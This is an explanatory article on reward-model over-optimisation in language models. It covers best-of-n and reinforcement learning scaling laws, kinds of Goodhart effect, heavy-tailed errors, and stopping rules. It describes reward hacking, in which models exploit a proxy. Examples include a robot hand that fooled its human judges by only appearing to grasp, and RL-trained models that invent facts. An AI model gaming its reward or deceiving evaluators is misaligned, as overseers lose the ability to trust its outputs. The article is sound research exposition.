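### A reward model in place of the human

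The base policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human demonstrations of following instructions. It generated pairs of answers to a broad range of prompts. The large gold reward model then labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers trained the smaller proxies on 90,000 of these labels and used the other 10,000 to measure the loss on unseen pairs. They then optimised against each proxy, with best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold reward.

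To make the curves comparable, all scores were shifted so that the base policy averages zero, and the gold reward was scaled to a variance of one. A gold reward of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the base policy's average.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-n returned these answers (the longer ones in paraphrase):

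| n | Selected answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rambling text about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

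Best-of-n selects the right answer, a sponge, at n = 10, but at larger n it selects worse answers with higher proxy scores. The gold reward model also makes mistakes, since it scores the pothole above the sponge. Results for single prompts are often this erratic, but the average over many prompts rises and then falls smoothly.

### The law for best-of-n

Gao and colleagues describe the hump with a short formula. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and R the average gain in gold reward. For best-of-n, they found

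R = d(α − βd)

The coefficient α is the curve's slope at the start, where selection helps most, and β determines how quickly the curve bends down. Both coefficients depend on the proxy.

The curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero, at d = α/(2β). Its height there is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the position of the peak.) At d = α/β, twice the distance to the peak, the gain has fallen back to zero. Beyond that point, the selected answer is worse on average than a random one.

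Suppose the peak lies at d = 2. The KL divergence there is 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches at n ≈ 150. The gain vanishes at d = 4, or 16 nats, which takes about 24 million answers. In between, the curve looks like this:

| n | KL (nats) | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 64% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 90% |
| 150 | 4.0 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 95% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 66% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 38% |
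| 24,000,000 | 16.0 | 0% |

True quality changes little over a wide range of n around its peak. Any n from about 17 to 2,800 gets at least 90% of the peak gain, so a developer who misjudges the best n by a factor of five loses little of that gain. On this curve, best-of-60,000 is hardly better than best-of-4 but needs 15,000 times as many answers.

The peak's position is also very sensitive to β. Halving β doubles the height of the peak and quadruples its KL divergence. In this example, that would move the peak from 150 answers to 24 million, far more than anyone would draw for one prompt.

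### How well the law holds up

A formula with two adjustable coefficients can fit many hump-shaped curves, so a good fit alone is weak evidence. The researchers therefore tested the formula beyond the data they had used to choose it. They settled on it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000. The formula predicted the gold reward well in the new range. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. A straight line in d looked about right but fitted poorly.

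The first term of the law agrees with the normal-noise model from the previous section. In that model, best-of-n raises the gold reward by ρ times the expected maximum of n normal draws. That maximum is close to 1.3d for every n from 2 to 1,000, so the gold reward would rise almost linearly with d, with a slope of about 1.3ρ. The second term, βd², measures how far the gold reward falls below that line when real proxies are used. Gao and colleagues attribute this shortfall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

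There is also a mathematical reason to expect this shape at low selection pressure. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, studied the exponential reweighting that best-of-n approximates. For small KL divergences, they derive a gain of

A√KL + B × KL

plus smaller terms. This is the best-of-n law with A in place of α and B in place of −β. A equals √2 times the correlation between proxy and gold reward, times the standard deviation of the gold reward. B depends on whether items with extreme proxy scores are better or worse than average, and on how lopsided the distribution of proxy scores is.

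They tested this on summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. In each dataset they estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gain in human ratings on the rest. Using both terms gave smaller errors than using A alone. But the tests stop at 0.1 nats, which is less selection than best-of-2 applies. Almost any smooth curve looks like a straight line with a slight bend near its starting point, so these results support only the rising part of the law and don't test whether quality later falls as predicted.

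### What moves the peak

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy while holding the base policy and the data constant. Both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward began to fall only under stronger selection. The trend was regular enough to predict the peak gold reward for a given proxy size.

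More training data also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, although α and β followed less regular trends. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size stayed near chance. Going over the same data again did not help:

| Training data | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| None (chance level) | 0.693 |
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
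| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

The extra passes left the gold reward unchanged, while 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. Larger proxies didn't need notably fewer comparisons to pass the threshold. The researchers note that this contradicts other internal OpenAI results and may be peculiar to their set-up.

Gao and colleagues found only weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on unseen pairs tolerate the same amount of selection, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on. They compared the loss with the gold reward at n = 1,000 across many combinations of proxy size and data size. If the relationship were reliable, a developer could estimate a safe n from a validation set. However, like pairwise accuracy, the loss doesn't show where in the ranking the errors fall.

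The size of the base policy mattered surprisingly little. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from selection, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

### Reinforcement learning spends more KL

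For reinforcement learning, a different formula fitted best:

R = d(α − β ln d)

This curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls more gently than the best-of-n curve. The gain disappears at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, compared with four times for best-of-n. The formula can't hold close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives the researchers tried either predicted the later part of the curve worse or needed a third coefficient.

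Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. The divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence is unrelated to reward. For example, a policy that switched from "big" to "large" in every answer would diverge from the base policy without becoming better or worse.

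This is why Gao and colleagues warn against comparing the two methods by KL divergence. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first, but its gold reward peaked higher. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that, at the same average proxy reward, people rated summaries from the two methods about equally, although the reinforcement learning policy was further from the base policy.

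A common safeguard in reinforcement learning is to reduce the reward by a penalty for KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved, but at any given divergence the gold reward was no higher than without it. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Another safeguard is to collect new labels and retrain the reward model between rounds of training. The law gives an estimate of the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k with unchanged coefficients, and the distances add up, the total gain is

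k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

So k rounds add βd × ln k to the gold reward. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds on a benchmark with simulated preferences. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from one round to the next because the reward models came closer to the true preferences. This agrees with the direction of the estimate, but it also means the coefficients changed between rounds, while the formula assumes they stay constant.

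### The same hump without a separate reward model

Direct preference methods train the language model on the preference pairs, without a reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, each with seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the model close to its starting point. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones.

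As the models moved further from their starting point, their win rate rose and then fell. With a loose constraint, they often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the three methods. This effect of size is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly matters, because in direct methods the language model also serves as the reward model, and larger reward models are more robust.

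The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a parabola in KL divergence. But a parabola in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement learning formula did, so the general shape is better established than the exact formula.

### What human judges saw

All the gold rewards in Gao and colleagues' experiments come from a model. Two years earlier, Stiennon and colleagues ran a similar check with people. They trained a series of summarisation policies against an early version of their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with the human-written ones.

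Light optimisation made the summaries better. With more optimisation, human preferences fell increasingly below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with them. One policy, which ended up about 250 nats from its starting point, summarised a post about taking up gymnastics and another about a broken fridge with the same odd phrases, including "stubbornly postponees" and "negatively effecting". A reader can still tell what each post was about but would prefer a normal summary.

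Best-of-n could never reach 250 nats, because that would take about 10¹⁰⁹ answers per prompt. Stiennon and colleagues compared best-of-n selection using reward models and using ROUGE, up to n = 2,048 (6.6 nats). Human judges saw quality fall much more slowly with the reward models than with ROUGE. The human evidence for a steep fall therefore comes mainly from reinforcement learning, and there is much less of it for best-of-n with a learned reward model.

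### Noisy labels and later replications

The labels in the 2022 experiment were also unusually clean because the gold reward model labeled consistently, whereas people often disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt the experiment with public models. Their base policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences supplied the gold reward. They ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, which took about 700 GPU hours for 1,000 prompts.

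They reproduced the general pattern, but with clean labels the fall under best-of-n was hard to see. It became clear when they flipped 25% of the labels, a rate closer to the disagreement among human labellers. Clean labels may therefore have made the fall in the original curves look milder than it would be with a developer's human data.

Other experiments find few declines in the range they cover. *Whether or Where?* uses correctness as the gold reward. Across 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, using public pools of 32 answers per prompt, declines were rare and all occurred in code generation. The paper also tests four reward models on pools of 256 answers to mathematics problems. None showed a clear decline when it scored the question and answer together. One did when it was given only the answer, and the accuracy of its selected answers fell by six percentage points between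 n = 4 and n = 256.

These results are consistent with the law. On the example curve that peaks at 150 answers, best-of-256 keeps more than 99% of the peak gain, so a pool of that size would show no visible decline. Some scorers fail earlier, like the one in *From Curiosity to Caution*, whose picks were clearly worse by n = 512.

None of these replications re-estimates α and β for best-of-n. The largest, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, uses a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and up to 8,192 answers per prompt, but it measures how the peak grows with the number of training comparisons.

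In recent reinforcement learning results, the gold score sometimes levels off and sometimes falls steeply. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training with rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good answer, instead of a Bradley-Terry reward model. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score dropped 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

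Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found that true quality levelled off rather than falling sharply. They trained small Qwen and Llama models against Bradley-Terry proxies, with a KL penalty, and used the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold reward. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the rise in proxy reward was not matched by a rise in gold reward, but gold reward had dropped by at most 0.1 standard deviations from its peak. They attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, which would fit Gao and colleagues' view of the penalty as a form of early stopping.

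### When the gold reward misses the damage

Quality can fall seriously even when the average gold reward stays flat. Wang and colleagues also gave their models simple factual questions and questions about studies, laws and towns that don't exist. Models trained against the Qwen proxy invented details about the nonexistent items in 97% to 100% of cases. Models trained against the Llama proxy mostly stopped answering and explained how to look things up instead. The Llama model trained this way answered only 2% of the simple factual questions correctly, down from 35% before reinforcement learning. Few of the prompts used for the gold reward curve were of this kind, so these failures barely affected the average.

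Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their experiment is that it measures how far the proxy departs from the labels, but not how far the labels may depart from what people want. They cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The human judges approved, so a gold reward based on their choices would have counted this as a success.

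## Why more selection can pick worse answers

As n grows, best-of-n picks answers with higher reward-model scores, so its effect on quality depends on which answers score highest. More selection helps if those answers are excellent, but if the reward model overrates most of them, quality peaks and then falls.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, divide failures of this sort into four kinds:

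- Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A high score reflects partly quality and partly luck, so the selected answer is worse than its score suggests.
- Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches extreme cases, in which the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds.
- Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes and breaks the link between score and quality. A teacher who raises a pupil's marks has not taught the pupil anything.
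- Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with its own goals. In a story about colonial India, the British offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Gao and colleagues use this scheme to interpret their curves. They prove that independent normal noise, which the earlier conversion from accuracy to gold reward also assumes, reduces the gain from selection but never turns it into a loss. They therefore attribute the fall in gold reward mostly to extremal Goodhart, which they link to the coefficient β in their best-of-n law.

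*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount for noise. The discount helps forecast how good the selected answer will be. But if the noise is equally large for every answer, the discount shrinks all scores by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged, so best-of-n picks the same answer.

As an example of causal Goodhart, Gao and colleagues suppose that informative answers tend to be long. The reward model learns to reward length, and selection then favours long answers that are no more informative. They expect this effect to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data. By Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, the example isn't causal, because best-of-n chooses among existing answers without intervening on them. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects, because their models were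 too weak to manipulate a reward model, and they warn that their scaling laws may not hold for models that can.

### When longer answers stop being better

Length also illustrates extremal Goodhart. Suppose the lengths of the base policy's answers to a prompt are normally distributed, with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50. Suppose also that an answer's quality, measured by gold reward, is x − x²/4, where x is its length in standard deviations above the mean. Going from 200 to 250 words then adds 0.75 points, going from 250 to 300 adds another 0.25, and beyond 300 words extra length lowers quality. The reward model, however, has learned only that longer is better.

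Such a reward model looks almost perfect on random pairs. It ranks a pair wrongly only if the two answers together exceed 600 words, which happens in 0.2% of pairs, so its pairwise accuracy is 99.8%. Best-of-n nevertheless goes past the ideal length:

| n | Average length of the selected answer | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 251 words | 0.89 |
| 16 | 288 words | 1.16 |
| 32 | 304 words | 1.19 |
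| 100 | 325 words | 1.14 |
| 1,000 | 362 words | 0.83 |

The gain disappears at around 50,000 answers. The curve has roughly the same shape as Gao and colleagues' law for best-of-n. The length of the selected answer grows almost in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence, so a penalty on the square of length acts like their βd² term.

Manheim and Garrabrant would call this model insufficiency, since the reward model has fitted a straight line to a curve that looks nearly straight where most of the data lie. Their other form of extremal Goodhart is a change of regime. For instance, the language model might have started to repeat itself in most answers above 500 words, which no amount of data on shorter answers would reveal. *Embedded Agency* considers extremal Goodhart the more worrying kind because it often comes with little or no warning, as in the example, where all the results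 up to n = 16 suggest that more selection is better.

These numbers are invented, but Gao and colleagues report that in other experiments their optimised models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

### When the error has the heavier tail

The proof that noise alone does no harm assumes that the noise is either normally distributed or small and bounded. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyze other kinds of noise. They write the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error and examine which of the two accounts for extreme proxy rewards.

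The answer depends on the tails of the two distributions. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Wealth and financial returns are common examples.

An answer with a proxy reward of 10 could have a gold reward of 5 and an error of 5, or a gold reward of 0 and an error of 10. If the gold reward and the error both follow standard normal distributions, the even split is about 70 billion times as likely, because one extreme value is much rarer than two moderately large ones. If the error instead has a density proportional to 1/(1 + x²)², which has the same variance but a heavy tail, the combination of an ordinary answer and an error of 10 is about 18,000 times as likely as the even split.

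Averaging over all the combinations gives the expected gold reward at each proxy reward:

| Proxy reward | Expected gold reward, normal error | Expected gold reward, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the best answers score around 3, and the further a score is above that, the more likely it reflects error. About one answer in 1,000 scores above 6, so best-of-1,000 usually picks one of these.

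Kwa and colleagues prove the general result for a rule that accepts only answers above a threshold, which resembles best-of-n because best-of-n picks from roughly the top 1/n. As the threshold rises, the average gold reward of accepted answers falls back to the base policy's average if three conditions hold:

- The error is independent of the gold reward.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. When the sum of two such errors is very large, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it.
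- The gold reward has a finite average, and its upper tail is thinner than the error's by more than a factor of the threshold itself.

This outcome is called catastrophic Goodhart. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is thinner than any exponential, the gold reward of accepted answers instead grows without limit, as long as quality has no upper limit.

Even in the catastrophic case, extreme scores only become uninformative, so the selected answer is no better or worse than a random one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines which applies.

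Kwa and colleagues mainly study the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A policy could then make errors above 1,000 occur once in a thousand answers instead of once in a billion. This would raise the average proxy reward by 1.5 points with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats, and 99.9% of the answers would stay the same. With a heavy enough tail, a policy can therefore get a huge proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality. Best-of-n can't concentrate on rare answers as sharply because it makes an answer at most n times as likely. The change in this example would require an n of at least a million.

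In reinforcement learning, a light-tailed or bounded reward prevents this failure. Squashing the proxy reward into a fixed range doesn't protect best-of-n, which would still pick the same answers because their ranking doesn't change.

### Tails in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts from Llama 7B-chat. The scores of the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed, as did the Pythia-based model's scores of the random strings. The distribution of Starling's scores of the random strings was ambiguous.

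Drawing 16,000 samples can't reliably find strings much rarer than one in 16,000, so they also searched for high-scoring strings with a method designed to find jailbreaks. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but Llama would almost never produce it. A policy that returned it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points.

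Kwa and colleagues conclude that the scores are consistent with light tails. This suggests that the errors have light tails too, but doesn't prove it, and the researchers couldn't search every possible string. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, selection should keep working, but Gao and colleagues saw it fail. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error depends on quality. Answers with large errors may have features that raise the reward model's score but that people dislike, such as extreme length. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the public ones.

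A footnote in their paper shows that the result can fail when the error depends on the gold reward, even if every error is normal and averages zero. The gold reward is standard normal. Answers within one standard deviation of average get an error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers get their exact gold reward. At a proxy reward of 6, answers from the noisy group outnumber answers with a gold reward of 6 by more than 300,000 to 1. The footnote gives zero as the limit of the gold reward under ever stronger selection, but the limit is 1, because the best answers in the noisy group need the least error to reach any given score. With either limit, strong selection misses the excellent answers. This is a case of the theorem in *Whether or Where?* about noise whose size varies with quality.

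### The best correct answer against the best wrong one

When answers are either right or wrong, an analysis of best-of-n doesn't have to separate each score into quality and error. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) starts from the observation that best-of-n succeeds exactly when the highest-scoring correct answer in the pool outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. If the base policy is right with probability p, a large pool of n answers contains about np correct answers and n(1 − p) wrong ones, and each group has its own distribution of scores.

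With two draws, selection matters only if one answer is right and the other wrong. Going from n = 1 to n = 2 therefore changes the success rate by

p(1 − p)(2A − 1)

where A is the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one, or in other words the pairwise accuracy on such pairs. Selection helps at first if A is above one half. As n goes to infinity, A drops out and only the upper tails matter. Yano and colleagues distinguish four patterns:

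| A | Group with the dominant upper tail | Success rate as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Correct answers | Rises towards 100% |
| Below 50% | Correct answers | Falls at first, then rises towards 100% |
| Above 50% | Wrong answers | Rises at first, then falls towards 0% |
| Below 50% | Wrong answers | Falls towards 0% |

If the two tails match closely enough, the success rate settles somewhere in between, but with normal scores this requires identical distributions.

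Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers are normally distributed, with means μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw. The third pattern, in which accuracy rises and then falls as n grows, occurs when μc > μw and σw > σc. Correct answers score higher on average, but wrong answers' scores are more spread out, so with enough samples the highest score eventually comes from a wrong answer.

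The best of n normal draws lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. Setting μc + σc√(2 ln n) equal to μw + σw√(2 ln n) gives the point at which the wrong answers catch up:

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

With an average lead of one point and standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.3, n* is about 260. Small changes in the spread of the wrong answers move it enormously, while pairwise accuracy barely changes:

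| σw (with σc = 1.0) | Accuracy on correct–wrong pairs | n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 75% | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 1.2 | 74% | 270,000 |
| 1.3 | 73% | 260 |
| 1.5 | 71% | 7 |

Of two reward models with measured accuracies of 74% and 71%, one works under any practical amount of selection and the other fails with only a small pool of answers. A developer who saw only those accuracies would probably consider the models similar.

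The formula is only a rough guide to the best n. It ignores p, and √(2 ln n) overstates the top score. For standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.3 and a base policy that is right half the time, numerical integration gives these success rates:

| n | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 260 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 61% | 68% | 71% | 69% | 64% | 57% | 43% |

The success rate peaks at around 16 answers, long before n*, and doesn't drop back to 50% until n is between 3,000 and 4,000. Yano and colleagues describe n* as the scale on which the wrong answers catch up, not as the exact optimum, although it was close to the best n in their simulations.

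Even when the scores of correct answers have the longer upper tail, an imperfect selector improves slowly as the number of sampled answers, n, grows. A perfect checker fails with probability (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that a single answer is correct, so its failure rate shrinks exponentially. For an imperfect selector whose scores are normally distributed, with equal averages for correct and wrong answers and a standard deviation 1.3 times as large for correct ones, the failure rate eventually shrinks only by a factor of between four and five for each tenfold increase in n.

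A heavy upper tail in the scores does no harm if the answers in it are correct. Reversal can also occur without heavy tails, as these examples show, since every distribution in them is normal.

### How often wrong answers are more spread out

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 stored answers per pair. The problems came from two mathematics benchmarks, a set of formal proofs, and a programming contest collection. The team scored the answers with six reward models that rank highly on RewardBench 2, including four from the Skywork series.

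Across six reward models and three combinations of benchmark and language model, correct answers had the higher average score in all 18 cases, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. The two exceptions both involve the Skywork model based on Qwen3 4B. Of the individual problems, 71% had both a higher average for correct answers and a larger variance for wrong ones. If scores are normally distributed, this combination means that drawing more samples eventually makes best-of-n more likely to pick a wrong answer.

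That figure is little help in predicting whether reversal happens at a practical n. On school mathematics problems answered by Llama 3 8B, the reported figures for a reward model called RAMO imply n* ≈ 22. For the Skywork model based on Qwen3 8B, on harder problems answered by Pythia 12B, the variance is 19 for correct answers and 20 for wrong ones, and the averages differ by 4.4 points. Wrong answers are again more spread out, but n* is far larger than the number of answers anyone could generate. Across all the problems, the success rate kept rising up to n = 8,192 for each of the four reward models with published figures.

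Variance is also an imperfect measure of the upper tail. On the school mathematics problems, the scores of wrong answers had longer lower tails than upper ones for every reward model, and a long lower tail raises the variance without affecting best-of-n. The normal distribution didn't always fit well either. The scores of wrong answers from Pythia 12B passed a standard normality test on about 45% of problems with Skywork's Llama-based reward model but only about 5% with RAMO.

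### A stopping rule without labels

At inference nobody knows which answers are correct, so the two averages and spreads can't be computed directly. Yano and colleagues estimate them from the scores alone. As answers arrive, their method fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores. It treats the component with the higher average as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones. Once it has drawn at least 32 answers, it stops if the component with the lower average has the larger spread and the estimated n* is no larger than the number drawn so far. It then returns the highest-scoring answer.

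The higher component doesn't always hold the correct answers. Wrong answers had the higher average score on 11% of problems. The rule does damage mainly when correct answers also have the larger spread, because a correct answer could then have won with more samples. This combination occurred on only 1.4% of problems. Requiring a gap of at least one point between the averages cuts that to 0.4% and still leaves 57% of all problems as candidates for stopping. A mixture model will also fit two components when every answer is wrong, in which case n* has no useful meaning.

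With a budget of 8,192 answers, the results were:

| Reward model | Success rate, all problems: full budget | With stopping | Success rate, reversal cases: full budget | With stopping | Answers saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3 1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
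| RewardBench 2 team's Llama 3.1 8B | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

The rule reduced the number of answers sampled by a fifth to a third, with almost no loss in overall accuracy. In the cases where selection made the answers worse, the rule recovered only part of the loss. With the Skywork model based on Qwen3 8B, the success rate on these cases was 16.2% at n = 256, almost twice what the rule achieved with the full budget. This fits the calculation above, in which n* came well after the peak. Where sampling more answers kept improving accuracy, stopping early could only save computation.

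Yano and colleagues also compared their rule with five versions of the stopping method by Kalayci and colleagues, which aims for a high proxy reward. With the same average compute, their rule did about as well or better, with the clearest advantage at large compute budgets. The rule depends on scores forming two groups, and Yano and colleagues haven't tested it on open-ended tasks.

### Why small pools don't predict large ones

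The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a tool from signal detection, exactly describes how the tails of the correct and wrong answers' score distributions compare, without assuming that scores are normal. If we accept every answer that scores above a threshold, the true positive rate is the share of correct answers accepted, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers accepted. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls from the top score to the bottom gives a curve from (0, 0), where we accept nothing, to (1, 1), where we accept everything. A scorer that guesses at random follows the diagonal.

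The area under the curve is the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one (*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, 2026). This probability, A, determines how accuracy changes when going from one sampled answer to two.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that, for a single problem, the accuracy of best-of-n depends only on p and the ROC curve. Let T(F) be the true positive rate at false positive rate F. Then

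accuracy = 1 − (1 − p) × n × ∫ [(1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))]^(n−1) dF

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The expression in square brackets is the chance that a random answer scores below the threshold at F. A wrong answer at that threshold wins only if all n − 1 others score lower, which explains the power. Any of the n answers could be that wrong answer, which explains the factors n and 1 − p.

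As n grows, the power wipes out everything except the part of the curve near F = 0, the strictest thresholds. If the curve starts at the origin with slope s, accuracy converges to

sp / (sp + 1 − p)

The slope at the origin measures how much more common the top scores are among correct answers than among wrong ones. If the top scores are 20 times as common among correct answers and the base policy is right 30% of the time, accuracy levels off at about 90%. It reaches 100% only if the slope is infinite or some share of the correct answers outscores every wrong answer.

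Accuracy never falls as n grows if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope only decreases from left to right. The curve is concave when a higher score always makes an answer more likely to be correct. This condition fails in the example with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.3. There, the probability that an answer is correct rises with its score up to 2.4 points above the average wrong answer, then falls. Beyond 4.6 points above that average, an answer is more likely to be wrong than the base rate would suggest.

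Dorner and colleagues also prove that results from small pools can't predict what accuracy will approach as the pool grows. For any scorer whose accuracy converges to less than 100%, and any pool size, there are two other scorers with nearly the same accuracy up to that size, but one's accuracy later goes to zero and the other's goes to 100%. Suppose one answer in 100,000 is wrong but gets the top score. Such answers change the accuracy of best-of-n by less than one percentage point for every n up to 1,000, but best-of-1,000,000 returns one almost every time. If the ROC curve is known to be concave, accuracy can't fall as the pool grows, but you still can't tell from a small pool how far it will rise.

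Their experiments used Qwen3 and Llama models both to answer mathematics questions and to score the answers from 0 to 10. These scorers are not Bradley-Terry models, but the theory applies to any score. For individual questions, they generated 1,000 answers, estimated the ROC curves from them, and used the curves to predict best-of-n accuracy closely. On one question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, different scorers gave almost identical results up to n = 3 and then diverged. Over the whole test set, scorers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed equally well with few answers, but the larger one did better with more.

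They also tested the threshold method described earlier, which they call rejection sampling. If the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of answers, and both methods converge to the same limit. Switching methods can therefore save computation, but it can't raise this limit, which is set by the top scores.

To find that ceiling, a developer has to check whether the highest-scoring answers are correct. *Whether or Where?* therefore presents its tail test as an audit to run before deployment, with correctness verified independently of the reward model.

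## How much selection a reward model can bear

Auditing the highest-scoring answers tests an existing reward model. A developer who plans to improve one, say by collecting ten times as many labels, also needs to know how much larger n can then be. Researchers have studied this limit in two ways, by relating it to the number of comparisons the reward model was trained on and by relating it to the size of the errors the model still makes.

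### What M comparisons can support

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives the most that any selection rule could gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. In its simplified setting, all prompts share one large collection of possible answers, and each answer has its own gold reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer is a valid candidate for a given prompt with probability p. The M compared pairs are chosen without knowledge of the rewards or future prompts. The base policy ignores reward, so its answers average a gold reward of μ. A selection rule can use the comparison results to favour some candidates, as long as its choices stay within K nats of the base policy on average.

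The parameter p represents how well comparisons carry over between prompts. If p is 1, every compared answer is a candidate for every prompt, and if p is 0.01, only one in a hundred is useful for a given prompt.

The gain in gold reward is then at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The limit from K applies even to a rule that knows every gold reward. Its proof starts from a standard inequality: the average of any quantity f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Let f be t times the amount by which the chosen answer's gold reward exceeds μ. Under the base policy that reward is normal, so the average of e^f is at most e^(t²σ²/2), and therefore

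t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

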